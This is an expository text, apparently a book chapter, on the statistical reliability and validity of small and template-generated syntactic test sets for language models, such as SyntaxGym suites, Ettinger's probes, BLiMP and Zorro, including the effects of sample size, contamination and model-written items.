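Model A's lead of four items can't be statistically significant. Even in the most favourable case, where the models disagree on only four items and A gets all four right, the two-sided p-value is 0.125. Ettinger found that the larger BERT model predicted the expected word for 12 texts and the smaller one for eight. This difference also isn't statistically significant, whichever texts each model got right, although Ettinger wrote that the larger model "soundly outperforms" the smaller one.

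The difference in agreement scores among the billion-parameter models tested by Wang, Tu and colleagues is closer to the threshold for significance. The best and worst of the five models probably differed by seven items out of 57. If the items that only one of the two got right split 7 to 0 or 8 to 1, the difference would be significant, but at 9 to 2 it would not. The standard should also be stricter, because five models make ten pairs, and picking the most extreme pair makes a chance difference more likely.

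Researchers can estimate in advance how many items they need. Miller's formula, for a model that gives the same score every time, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · ω²/δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' scores, and the two numbers set a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. With ω² = 1/9, which Miller considers reasonable, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. With 24 items and the same assumptions, the difference would have to be about 19 points. Miller's example uses scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Pass-or-fail scores usually vary more, so the real figure for a suite is probably higher.

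### Sentences as a sample

These calculations treat the items as a sample of possible sentences. Many psychologists once treated only the participants as a sample, a mistake that Herbert Clark named the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the thought experiment he used.

Suppose that people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. Two researchers each pick some nouns and verbs at random. One happens to get easier nouns and finds that people spell nouns better, while the other happens to get easier verbs and finds the reverse. With enough participants, both results will be statistically significant and will hold up when new people spell the same words. Both results are true of the words tested, but not of nouns and verbs in general.

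*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* reports simulations by Forster and Dickinson in which tests that ignored one source of variation produced too many false positives. In extreme cases the rate was ten or more times what was intended, so a test with an intended rate of 5% could give a false positive half the time.

Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues replied in 1999 that careful matching greatly reduces the problem, according to a summary by Schuurman (2011). That is a good defence of items like the one about the ship, because both versions contain *remained* and the word's general difficulty cancels out. The researcher in the thought experiment compares different words, so an easy batch of nouns looks like an effect. But matching can't make the effect equally large in every item. The comma might help a lot in the sentence about the ship and very little in the one about the dog,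 and the researcher might have happened to write mostly sentences like the one about the ship.

Mixed-effects models, the type of regression that Futrell and colleagues used, represent both kinds of variation. For item *i* in two conditions, with *x* = 0 for the control and *x* = 1 for the garden path, the surprisal is

S = (β₀ + uᵢ) + (β₁ + vᵢ)x + error.

The fixed effects are β₀, the average surprisal in the control, and β₁, the average garden-path effect. The random effects are uᵢ, which reflects how hard the item is in general, and vᵢ, which reflects how far its garden-path effect is from the average. The more vᵢ varies across items, the less certain the estimate of β₁. With human data, researchers add similar terms for each participant. Huang and colleagues did this, then used the item terms to estimate how much each sentence slowed people down. *Community size rather than grammatical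 complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) treats both items and participants as random effects when comparing people with models on a grammar test that uses invented words.

A single language model gives only one surprisal per item in each condition, so the program can't separate vᵢ from the error. The researcher can use a simpler analysis, subtracting one condition from the other within each item and testing whether the 24 differences average zero. For the ship design, the researcher calculates each item's interaction instead.

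### Counting mangoes

Ball and colleagues applied Clark's point to claims about GPT-4. They gave it random lists of the words *mango* and *peach* and asked how many times *mango* appeared. On 500 lists of 20 words, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time. By the usual formula, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

GPT-4 got 76.2% right when the list came before the question instead of after it. When the order stayed the same but the words were changed to *airedale* and *aspidistra*, it got 29.6% right. It was also better at multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit one (80%) than a two-digit number by a four-digit one (69%).

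The four-point margin covers only random variation in which lists the program generated. A claim that GPT-4 could count 20 items correctly 48% of the time would be true only of the one wording and one pair of words tested. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin of error is only a lower bound, because it leaves out everything the researcher held constant. This argument holds however well later models count.

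The problem should be less severe for matched sentences. An unfamiliar word like *airedale* would raise surprisal in every condition, so much of the increase would cancel when the conditions are compared. But if every item in a suite follows the pattern *As the ship crossed the waters*, the results may not apply to garden paths that begin with *because* or have a longer first clause.

### A thousand sentences that count as ten

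Generating more sentences from one template looks like an easy way to shrink the interval. How much it helps depends on how similar the results are. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's results on two sentences from the same template. It is 0 if passing one says nothing about passing the other, and 1 if the model passes all of them or fails all of them. For *n* sentences whose scores have variance σ², *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance of the average as

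(σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)r].

For independent sentences it would be σ²/n. The *n* correlated sentences are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With *n* = 1,000 and *r* = 0.1, this is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Ten thousand sentences would still be worth about 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same ceiling for repeated answers to one problem and recommends adding problems instead. For grammar tests, the equivalent is to add templates. A thousand sentences divided equally among 20 templates, with the same *r*, would be worth about 170.

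The right value of *r* depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that the model handles this template, the template is fixed and its sentences may be close to independent, so the effective number may be close to 1,000. If the claim is about garden paths in general, the template is one of many the researcher could have used. Its quirks affect all 1,000 sentences, and the effective number is about 10. A score of 75% then has an interval of roughly 44% to 92%, wider than the interval for 24 independent items.

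Handwritten items aren't necessarily independent either. The 24 items in a suite share a design and usually an author, and if their correlation were also 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about seven independent items. This is a good reason to test a construction with several designs, as Hu and colleagues did with their two kinds of control for the ship sentence. We also can't estimate *r* from a set with only one template or design, because there is nothing to compare it with.

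In some large tests the correlation is much higher than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,690 questions about industrial maintenance, generated from 118 rules written by experts. The correlation between questions from the same rule was about 0.9, so the full set gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this raised the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5, which was too large to separate the top three models.

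Allowing for differences between templates can also change a conclusion. In 2025 Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that 25 models did worse on 5,000 variants of school mathematics problems than on the 100 originals, and took this as evidence that the models could not really reason. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, using a mixed-effects analysis that gave each of the 100 templates its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for the change in four of the eight. A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model did equally well on both sets, but the 5,000 questions don't seem to be enough evidence for the original claim about all 25 models.

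### Getting more out of a small set

The easiest improvement is to analyse differences in surprisal instead of passes and failures. Miller gives an example of how much information rounding can discard. If a model's probabilities of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12. Rounding each one to 0 or 1 raises the variance to 1/4, so you need three times as many questions for the same precision.

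For the ship design, suppose that the interaction averages 3 bits over 24 items, with a standard deviation of 4.4 bits (both figures are invented). The 95% interval for the average is 1.1 to 4.9 bits, which is clearly above zero. If the interactions follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of them would be positive, so the same model might score 18 out of 24. The average is stronger evidence than the score that the effect exists, but it doesn't show how many items the model failed. Bits are also awkward for comparing models, because a model that makes more confident predictions can show larger differences without distinguishing good sentences from bad any more reliably.

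A model's score may also reflect chance differences in training, so one trained network is like one participant. Training the same model several times, from different random starting points, lets a researcher make claims about that type of model instead of a single network. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than five independent models to treat their results as essentially descriptive.

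Testing five training runs of a model on the same 24 items is not equivalent to testing it on 120 different items. If the items are unusually easy, every run's score will be too high. Hardly anyone could afford to retrain the largest models, and outsiders can't retrain commercial ones at all.

Pooling suites increases the number of items. Hu and colleagues' 34 suites contain roughly 800 items in total, which would give a margin of about three points on an overall score of 75% if the items were independent. But some suites are much harder than others, and five have a lengthened version that adds little new vocabulary, so the items aren't independent. Bowyer and colleagues argue that results from different sub-tasks can't count as one uniform sample, and that researchers should analyse each sub-task separately. Doing so brings back the wide intervals for each construction. Pooling gives a more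 precise estimate of average performance across the suites, but someone who wants to know about reflexive pronouns still has only the reflexive items.

Reporting an interval with every score takes almost no work and would discourage readers from ranking models by a difference of two or three items. When two models take the same test, Miller also recommends reporting an interval for the difference between their scores. If the items come in groups, the calculation should account for the grouping. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error. Bowyer and colleagues warn that Miller's correction is unreliable for small sets and prefer a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ.

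All of these intervals assume that the items resemble a random sample from some larger collection. Miller describes that collection as hypothetical and unseen, and for grammar tests it is hard to say what it contains. People write garden-path sentences rather than drawing them at random, discard the ones that sound odd, and often keep the ones that make the effect clearest. A Wilson interval of 55% to 88% therefore describes how the model might do on more items written by the same people in the same way, but not on sentences that someone else wrote for the same construction.

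## Do the results hold on new sentences built to the same design?

Ettinger warned that her test sets for BERT were too small for strong conclusions and suggested that later researchers expand them. *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) expanded two of them, the simple negation sentences about robins and the role-reversal sentences about customers and waitresses. Most of the 22 models tested scored far lower on the new sentences. Those models are now obsolete, but the study still shows how hard it is to write more items of the same kind.

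### From 18 pairs to 750

Shivagunde and colleagues enlarged the negation set in two ways. They used a program to fill the template *A robin is a bird*, *A robin is not a tree* with other words from a 1969 list of categories and their members, which gave 770 pairs. They also gave GPT-3, then one of OpenAI's largest models, an instruction and four example pairs and had it write more. It produced 12,000 sentences, of which they kept 1,500 (750 pairs). Most of the rejected sentences were duplicates, but some were wrong, such as *A flower is a rose*. The GPT-3 set was more varied, with 63 different final words against 23 in the template set.

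They used only GPT-3 for the role-reversal set because the original experiment had no further list of roles to use in a template. GPT-3 wrote 4,700 sentences, and they removed 68% by hand, including *The camper reported which book the girl had eaten*, which left another 750 pairs. Generating both sets cost about $60.

### What happened to the scores

A model passed a sentence if the expected word was among its five most probable predictions. The table shows the percentage of sentences passed, with a range for families that include several models. Shivagunde and colleagues attribute the scores on the original sets to *Life after BERT* (Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, 2022).

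| Family (number of models) | Negation, original | Negation, template | Negation, GPT-3 | Role reversal, original | Role reversal, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2) | 100 | 58–65 | 54–55 | 27–38 | 20–22 |
| DistilBERT (1) | 94 | 57 | 53 | 28 | 19 |
| RoBERTa (2) | 94 | 62–63 | 44–54 | 47–56 | 23–26 |
| ALBERT (8) | 33–100 | 10–48 | 12–48 | 17–53 | 10–29 |
| T5 (4) | 44–94 | 34–61 | 25–61 | 9–44 | 6–22 |
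| GPT-2 (4) | 0 | 48–64 | 38–53 | 0 | 11–19 |
| GPT-3 (1) | 94 | 66 | 63 | 44 | 25 |

Shivagunde and colleagues summarize the drops as 20 to 57 points. That range roughly fits the negation sets, where one large version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, fell from 100% to 43% on the template sentences. But the drops on role reversal in their table range from 3 to 30 points.

Chance is a poor explanation for drops this large. BERT got all 18 of the original negation sentences right, which gives a 95% interval of 82% to 100%, well above its new scores. Enlarging a set makes scores more precise, but it shouldn't lower nearly every model's score. The new sentences must differ from the old ones in some way that makes the expected word harder to predict.

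The scores in the negation columns show only how well a model completes sentences without *not*, such as *A robin is a*, because Shivagunde and colleagues followed Ettinger in counting only those sentences. For the sentences with *not*, they measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which adding *not* changed the model's first choice. The larger BERT model changed its first choice in 6 of the 18 original pairs (33%), in 54% of the template pairs and in 40% of the GPT-3 pairs. Sensitivity rose for 17 of the 22 models on the template version and for 18 on the GPT-3 version. Shivagunde and colleagues suggest that small test sets had skewed the earlier findings about BERT.

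A model counts as sensitive to negation if its first choice changes, even if the new choice is wrong, so this result does not show that BERT handles negation well. A model would count as sensitive if it chose *bird* after *A robin is a* and *robin* after *A robin is not a*, though both words make the second sentence false. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) tested four models on pairs that differ only in the presence of a negation. In a significant number of cases, each model's first choice was the word that the context ruled out. The baseline is also uncertain. Lialin and colleagues report that the larger RoBERTa model changed its predictions in 33% of cases and one ALBERT model in 5.5%, while the table by Shivagunde and colleagues gives 50% and 55.6% for the same models on the original set.

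### What the power figures mean

Shivagunde and colleagues also estimated the statistical power of each set to distinguish between its two best models.

| Set | Power |
|---|---|
| Role reversal, original | 0.26 |
| Role reversal, GPT-3 | 0.72 |
| Negation, original | 0.01 |
| Negation, template | 0.04 |
| Negation, GPT-3 | 1.00 |

The power of 0.01 on the original negation set reflects a tie more than the size of the set. Three models tied for first place with 100%, and McNemar's test uses only the items on which two models disagree. Two models that pass every item never disagree, so the test would find no difference between them however many items were added, as long as both kept passing. The set is still too small, because the test needs at least six disagreements to find a difference, and six sentences out of 18 is a gap of 33 points.

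The template version has low power for a similar reason. GPT-3 scored 65.9% and the larger BERT model 65.1%, a difference of about six sentences out of 770, which few researchers would care about. If the two models disagreed on 30% of the sentences (an invented figure), detecting a gap that small would take about 37,000 sentences by Miller's formula.

The 1.00 for the GPT-3 version is harder to interpret. The two best scores, 63.3% for GPT-3 and 60.9% for the largest T5 model, are 2.4 points apart, yet Shivagunde and colleagues put the smallest difference that the set can reliably detect at about 15 points. The T5 score may also be a copying error, since that model has identical results on both new negation sets at all four reported cutoffs (the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 words). The 0.72 for role reversal makes more sense. It corresponds to a detectable difference of about three points, which is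 the lead of the best ALBERT model (29.0%) over the larger RoBERTa model (26.1%).

Power also depends on which models a researcher compares, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adding sentences. They don't show whether the sentences are good test items either, because a test can separate two models very reliably by measuring something its designers didn't intend.

### Could people do it?

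Shivagunde and colleagues took 100 sentences from each new set and had two people complete each one with a single word. On the template negation sentences, people gave the expected word 58.5% of the time, and the best model's top prediction matched it about 40% of the time. On the GPT-3 negation sentences, people gave the expected word only 45.5% of the time, partly because the rules for this version accept more than one level of classification, so the expected word for an oak could be either *tree* or *plant*.

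On the role-reversal sentences, two people gave the expected word only 10% of the time, while one ALBERT model gave it 12.2% of the time. The two people agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.07).

An example of the design, *The librarian documented which journalist the celebrities had avoided*, shows why. The celebrities could just as well have *praised*, *sued* or *invited* the journalist. In Ettinger's set, the expected word was the one people gave most often in a cloze task, but in the new set it is whichever verb GPT-3 wrote. Nobody checked beforehand that people would choose that verb, so a model can understand the sentence perfectly and still fail to predict the expected verb.

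The examples given to GPT-3 may also have been flawed. The sample prompt that Shivagunde and colleagues print includes *The doctor treated which patient the nurse had examined*. This sentence has the same word order as the restaurant sentences but is ungrammatical, because English allows *forgot which patient* but not, in an ordinary statement, *treated which patient*.

The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headline. High scores on the old sets did not carry over to the new ones, but at least for role reversal, much of the drop may come from looser items. Data from two people and 100 sentences are too limited to show how much. To find out, researchers would need to have the same people complete the old and new sentences, then compare the models' drop with theirs. Comparing probabilities across the two orders of the nouns, as Ettinger did, would also help because it doesn't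 require the model to guess one particular verb.

Lialin and colleagues had noticed this problem in Ettinger's own sets. They judged 79.4% of the largest T5 model's answers to the common-sense texts plausible, though the expected word was among its top five answers only 58.8% of the time. One text requires the reader to know that Eeyore, from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, is a donkey, and only one of the four researchers could complete it correctly.

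### GPT-2's zeros

GPT-2, by contrast, did better on the new sentences. All four sizes scored exactly 0% on both original sets and up to 64% on the new ones. A model that can complete hundreds of sentences like *A robin is a* should be able to complete at least one of the original 18.

The zeros are probably an error. Shivagunde and colleagues credit the old scores to Lialin and colleagues, but the earlier paper's table of top-five scores has no rows for GPT-2. The GPT-2 models in that paper scored between 61% and 78% on the simple sentences without *not* when they only had to give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

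A likely cause is the space before a word. GPT-2's vocabulary has one entry for *bird* with a space in front and another without it, and a program that looked for the wrong entry would mark every answer as a failure. A similar fault seems to affect the new results too. On the template sentences, no GPT-2 model ever ranked the expected word first, though it was in the top ten 57% to 70% of the time. RoBERTa, which splits text into pieces in a similar way, shows the same pattern on role reversal.

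Lialin and colleagues found that BERT predicted the expected word in only 3% of the common-sense texts when there was no full stop after the gap, and in 52.9% when they added one. That difference is about as large as the biggest drop between the old and new sets, so anyone who enlarges a set should first check that the new program reproduces the old scores on the old items.

### Recombining the words of old items

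In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) enlarged the SyntaxGym suites by recombining parts of their existing sentences. Every sentence in a suite has the same regions in the same order, so a program can take the subject from one item, the preposition from another and the second noun from a third. For example, it could build *The farmer to the side of the architects* from the items about the farmer and the manager. Arora and colleagues removed by hand any options that led to doubtful grammar.

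CausalGym compares methods, related to activation patching, for finding where a model represents a grammatical feature. Some of these methods have to be trained on examples, and the SyntaxGym suites have fewer than 50 items each, so CausalGym provides 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs for each of 29 tasks, 28 of them from SyntaxGym.

The new format keeps the grammatical contrasts and the division into regions, but it drops the ungrammatical versions. A pair now consists of two good beginnings that need different continuations:

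- *The author near the senators* → *is*
- *The authors near the senators* → *are*

This makes the agreement test easier than the original. In SyntaxGym, the second noun always differs in number from the subject. Here the second noun is the same in both sentences, so *senators* is misleading after *author* but helpful after *authors*. The two center-embedding suites were left out because they provide no suitable pair of grammatical sentences. A pair also can't express the interaction in the ship design.

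Mixing words between items also undoes some of the careful word choices in the original sentences. One item uses *the waters* because a ship can cross them. Replacing its verb with the one from the item about the dog and the vet gives *As the ship scratched the waters*, which would pass a check for grammar alone but no longer tempts the reader in the same way to take *the waters* as the verb's object.

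On these tasks, average accuracy for models in the Pythia family ranged from 62% for the smallest (14 million parameters) to 89% for one with 6.9 billion, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models therefore still get most of the contrasts right when the sentence parts are recombined. The scores are weaker evidence about new vocabulary. Twenty options in each of four slots make 160,000 sentences, but these share only 20 grammatical subjects, so the effective sample is far smaller than 160,000.

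### When models write the items

Several later projects had newer models write new sentences outright. For *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote 350 pairs of positive and negative sentences in each of four languages (English, Vietnamese, French and Chinese). *Evaluating the Linguistic Knowledge of Dutch Large Language Models* describes a set that began with the 2 to 10 example pairs a reference grammar gives for each of 13 phenomena. The researchers used ChatGPT to bring each phenomenon up to 50 pairs and revised the results by hand.

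Revision by hand can catch bad grammar, but a sentence can sound fine and still fail as an experimental item. Alzahrani (2025) tested this in *The acceptability and validity of AI-generated psycholinguistic stimuli*. ChatGPT wrote 16 items with double subjects, whose halves either had the same structure (*a kind teacher and a diligent student*) or different ones (*a teacher who is kind and a diligent student*). In an earlier study with human-written sentences, second-language readers were faster when the structures matched. Twenty raters found ChatGPT's sentences more acceptable than the human-written ones, but when 31 second-language readers read them in a self-paced task, the expected difference did not appear. They took 982 ms on the second half of the subject when the structures matched and 1,018 ms when they didn't, a difference well within chance.

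The items may not be responsible for this result. The earlier study found its effect only in combination with a second factor, which Alzahrani left out, and the new readers did not read the human-written sentences for comparison. Even so, the result shows why high acceptability ratings are not enough. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends expert review and user ratings for model-written materials, followed by a manipulation check, which tests whether the materials produce the intended effect. Shivagunde and colleagues' cloze test was such a check, and their role-reversal items did badly on it.

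Having people check sentences is slow and expensive, so researchers may want to use models for this too. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested this approach on pairs that people had already judged. They used 348 English pairs from BLiMP, with about 20 judges per pair, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, with 12 judges per pair. For 19 of the English pairs, no more than half of the judges chose the intended good sentence.

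Three recent models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna) chose between the sentences in each English pair. They agreed with the human majority about 94% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they identified only 9% to 20% of the pairs that people had rejected, while a single human judge identified 47%. They missed the pair *James is pleasant to flee from* and *James is apt to flee from*, for example. The first is labeled as the good sentence, but only half of the judges preferred it. Since most labels are right, a checker that nearly always accepts them will look accurate but miss the few that are wrong.

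The models also flagged good pairs, and not at random. Tang and Qu tested ten smaller language models on the pairs that people accepted. When Gemini rated each sentence separately, the smaller models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs it flagged than on the ones it passed. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised their scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number of pairs at random. A Dutch replication, fully planned before any results came in, gave smaller effects in the same direction (13.4 and 1.6 points). The ranking of the ten models hardly changed.

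Tang and Qu suggest that models give low scores to the same unusual but correct sentences because the models are trained on similar text, but they did not test this. Whatever the cause, filtering a test set with one model will make other models look better than they are. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged pairs to human judges instead of deleting them. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian set, avoids the problem by using handwritten pairs and human judges. It has only about ten pairs per construction, but 50 to 56 native speakers judged each one.

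### What if the model has already read the items?

New sentences have an advantage over published ones because a model is less likely to have seen them in training. Psycholinguists print their materials in appendices, and researchers who test models share theirs in public code repositories. Both are on the internet, where developers collect training text. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* that many developers don't reveal what their models were trained on, so outsiders can't rule out contamination, meaning that the training text included the test.

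Contamination probably doesn't explain why BERT scored lower on Shivagunde and colleagues' new sentences. Google trained BERT on books and Wikipedia and released it in 2018, a year before Ettinger published her files. Yet BERT's scores on the negation sentences fell by 35 to 46 points, more than GPT-3's did.

Contamination may not raise a score, and it could even lower one. Suppose a model has memorized all four versions of the ship sentence from an appendix. It will then assign *remained* a high probability after all four beginnings. In the first invented scoring example, the surprisals were 12, 7, 8 and 6 bits, with an interaction of 3 bits. If memorization reduced all four surprisals to about 1 bit, the interaction would almost disappear, and the model would appear to show no garden-path effect.

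Memorization is a greater risk for sets with a single expected word. Ettinger's files label *lipstick* as the right ending, and a model that has memorized the label could give the right answer without working it out. Even a list with all the versions could help a model that learned which ones are bad from the asterisks or column headings. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions on experimental items.

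The closest evidence concerns ordinary prose. Larger language models tend to predict human reading times less well than smaller ones, and some researchers suspected that the larger models had memorized the texts. Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) tested this in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, using five collections of texts that people had read in experiments, including newspaper editorials and chapters of an Agatha Christie novel. They searched two bodies of training text, one of about 300 billion tokens and one of about 8.7 billion, for the longest run of tokens that also occurred in each passage. Most of the overlaps were short. Only one collection, the Provo Corpus, had passages that appeared in full, and most of those appeared fewer than ten times.

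Oh and colleagues then trained three small models on text that shared no run of more than 11 tokens with any passage. The larger models still predicted reading times less well, so memorization was not the cause. When they trained the models further on the passages, the fit to human reading times got worse, most of all for the largest model. That agrees with the argument about the ship sentence, since a model gives a memorized word a high probability, but the word stays just as hard for a human reader.

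They did not look at constructed items, and their method would need changes to do so. The ship sentence has ten words, so it could appear in full in a training text without exceeding an 11-token limit. Materials lists also tend to print alternatives together, as in *crossed/drifted*, which breaks up the run of matching tokens even though the whole item is there.

Another method needs no access to the training text. *RuBLiMP* (2024), a set of Russian minimal pairs, used a measure called MIN-K% PROB, which averages the log-probabilities of the least probable tokens in a sentence:

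M = (1/*m*) · Σ log p(tᵢ|t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the *m* tokens that make up the lowest K% of the sentence. A new sentence usually contains something the model did not expect, so a high value of M suggests that the model has seen the sentence before. The Russian set includes only pairs whose grammatical sentence passed this check for all 25 models in the study.

A filter that discards sentences without a surprising word would bias a test of garden paths. The least expected word in the ship sentence may well be *remained*, so the filter would tend to keep the items with the largest garden-path effects. It would be better to write new items, confirm that people respond to them as they do to the published ones, and then compare models' scores on the two sets. If only the models trained after the published items appeared did better on those items than on the new ones, contamination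 would be the likely reason.

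## How do these sets compare with large automatically generated ones?

A program can write a thousand test sentences in less time than a person needs for one good garden path. It works from a template, which is a sentence pattern with slots, and a list of words that can fill each slot. The simplest template in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, the 2018 paper by Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen, consists of *the*, a noun and a verb. Given two nouns (*author* and *pilot*) and two verbs (*laugh* and *smile*), the program does the following:

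1. It takes the first noun in the singular and adds the first verb in the matching form: *The author laughs.*
2. It switches the verb to the other form to make the bad sentence: *The author laugh.*
3. It repeats this for every other combination of noun and verb, which makes four pairs.
4. It starts again with plural nouns (*The authors laugh*, *The authors laughs*), which makes eight.

The real word list has ten nouns and seven verbs, so the template yields 10 × 7 × 2 = 140 pairs, or 280 sentences. Each new slot multiplies the total. The template behind *The farmer near the parents smiles* adds a preposition and a second noun, and it produces 44,800 sentences. (The paper puts its total at about 350,000 pairs, but the counts in its table add up to about 337,000 sentences, which would be half as many pairs.)

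### Templates based on human experiments

Template-generated sets and psycholinguistic items are related despite their difference in size. Marvin and Linzen took most of their contrasts from research on the mistakes people make, and another researcher, Ming Xiang, gave them materials from human experiments. For example, people confuse two nouns more easily when both refer to living things. Their set therefore includes sentences in which both nouns do, such as those about farmers and parents, and sentences in which only one does, such as *The movies that the author likes are good*. The program uses separate word lists for people and things so that it doesn't generate sentences like *The apple laughs*.

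A template can't match the care that goes into choosing words for a single item, and any flaw in a template appears in every sentence it produces. One template makes pairs like *No students have ever lived here* and *Most students have ever lived here*. A 5-gram model, which processes only five words at a time, chose the good sentence just 6% of the time, probably because *most students* is a more common phrase than *no students*. It scored 60% on a longer version of the contrast, partly because *that the* is more common than *that no*. Neither score has much to do with grammar, and generating more sentences from the same templates would only have given a more precise measure of phrase frequency.

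The results also varied with the words in the slots. In the three-word agreement sentences, an LSTM was right 94% of the time overall and 100% of the time with *is* and *are*, but only 60% of the time with *swims*. The score on a set of twenty handwritten sentences could therefore depend on how many of them happened to use *swims*.

### BLiMP

The best-known template-generated set is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which first appeared in 2019. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, in *BLiMP*, describe 67 patterns with 1,000 pairs each. The patterns fall into twelve groups, including agreement, islands, reflexive pronouns, and words like *any*. Here are pairs from four of the groups:

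| Group | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. |

BLiMP's program draws words at random from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 instead of producing every combination. Marvin and Linzen's set uses fewer than 200 words. Each word in BLiMP's vocabulary has labels for its grammar and meaning, so once the program has picked a verb, it can choose a subject and object that suit it.

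Warstadt and colleagues checked the output by having twenty people choose the better sentence in five pairs from every pattern. The majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of the pairs, and individual choices agreed with it 88.6% of the time. They kept a pattern if the majority was right on at least four of its five pairs, and only two patterns failed. This is good evidence that the templates express real contrasts, but weaker evidence about individual sentences, because people judged only 335 of the 67,000 pairs.

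### The advantages of size

The most obvious advantage of the large generated sets is coverage. BLiMP tests quantifiers, irregular verbs and several other topics that the suites by Hu and colleagues leave out. But a contrast can only go into BLiMP if it fits into two sentences of equal length that differ in at most one vocabulary item, which excludes the interaction in the ship sentences. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a full test of islands needs a factorial design, which BLiMP doesn't have.

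A large set can also detect small changes. Warstadt and colleagues retrained an LSTM on different amounts of text and found that each doubling of the text raised its score on islands by only about 0.4 percentage points. A suite of 24 items could not detect a change that small, because each item changes the score by about four points. But because the large set is built from templates, this precision applies to new sentences from the same patterns, not to islands in general.

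Once the program exists, new tests take little work to make. Kumon and Yanaka extended BLiMP's program to make the sentences for their study of *any* and of fillers and gaps. They wrote two templates for each construction and gave the second one entirely different vocabulary, to check whether a finding depended on particular words. By hand, they would have had to write every item twice.

Finally, a program can produce equal numbers of easy and hard cases. Linzen's counts showed that misleading nouns are rare in ordinary text. Marvin and Linzen included all four combinations of singular and plural nouns in sentences like the one about the farmer.

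### Passing without grammar

In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues argue that models can too easily pass sets of this kind for the wrong reasons. Besides BLiMP, they examined Zorro, a similar set with 23 patterns and only simple vocabulary. Philip Huebner and colleagues made Zorro in 2021 to test BabyBERTa, a small relative of BERT trained on about five million words, mostly speech to children.

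Vázquez Martínez and colleagues wrote a rule for each pattern that looks only at the spelling, order or number of words. One of Zorro's sentences is *the lie on the foot is flat*, where *lie* is a noun. The rule for this pattern counts the full stop as a word and checks two things:

- whether the second word ends in *s*
- whether the third word from the end is *are*, *were* or *do*

The rule accepts the sentence if both answers are yes or both are no. Here the second word is *lie* and the third from the end is *is*, so both answers are no and the rule accepts the sentence. Changing *lie* to *lies*, or *is* to *are*, makes the answers differ, so the rule rejects the changed sentence. The rule is right on 98.4% of the pairs. Its errors come from *feet* and *children*, plurals that don't end in *s*.

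Some of the rules are even simpler. You can solve a Zorro pattern about quantifiers by accepting whichever sentence contains *more* or *fewer*, and one about islands by picking the sentence whose third word from the end is *the*. In BLiMP, choosing the shorter sentence gives a perfect score on two of the seven binding patterns.

Overall, the rules scored 93.97% on Zorro and 84.35% on BLiMP, with perfect scores on 14 patterns in each. Their BLiMP score is slightly higher than that of GPT-2, which scored 83.0% and was the best model in the original study, and about four points lower than the average person's.

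### Models with a five-word window

The people who wrote the rules had seen the answers. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also trained two 5-gram models on the same child-directed speech as BabyBERTa. One predicted words and the other parts of speech, such as noun or verb.

| Average accuracy | Zorro | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 78.91% | 60.72% |
| Five-word window, words | 63.44% | 50.72% |
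| Five-word window, parts of speech | 57.59% | 37.93% |
| Correct if either window model was right | 83.43% | 68.32% |
| Hand-written rules | 93.97% | 84.35% |

At least one of the window models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 patterns and about a third of BLiMP's. This is a poor result for a neural network that is supposed to have learned grammar, and it shows that success on those patterns requires only familiarity with short strings.

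The fourth row of the table is less informative, though Vázquez Martínez and colleagues take its high combined score as a sign that many patterns depend on surface properties. Even two models that guess at random will be right more often when only one of them has to be. If the window models' errors were unrelated, their average scores would give a combined score of about 84% on Zorro and 69% on BLiMP, almost exactly what the models got.

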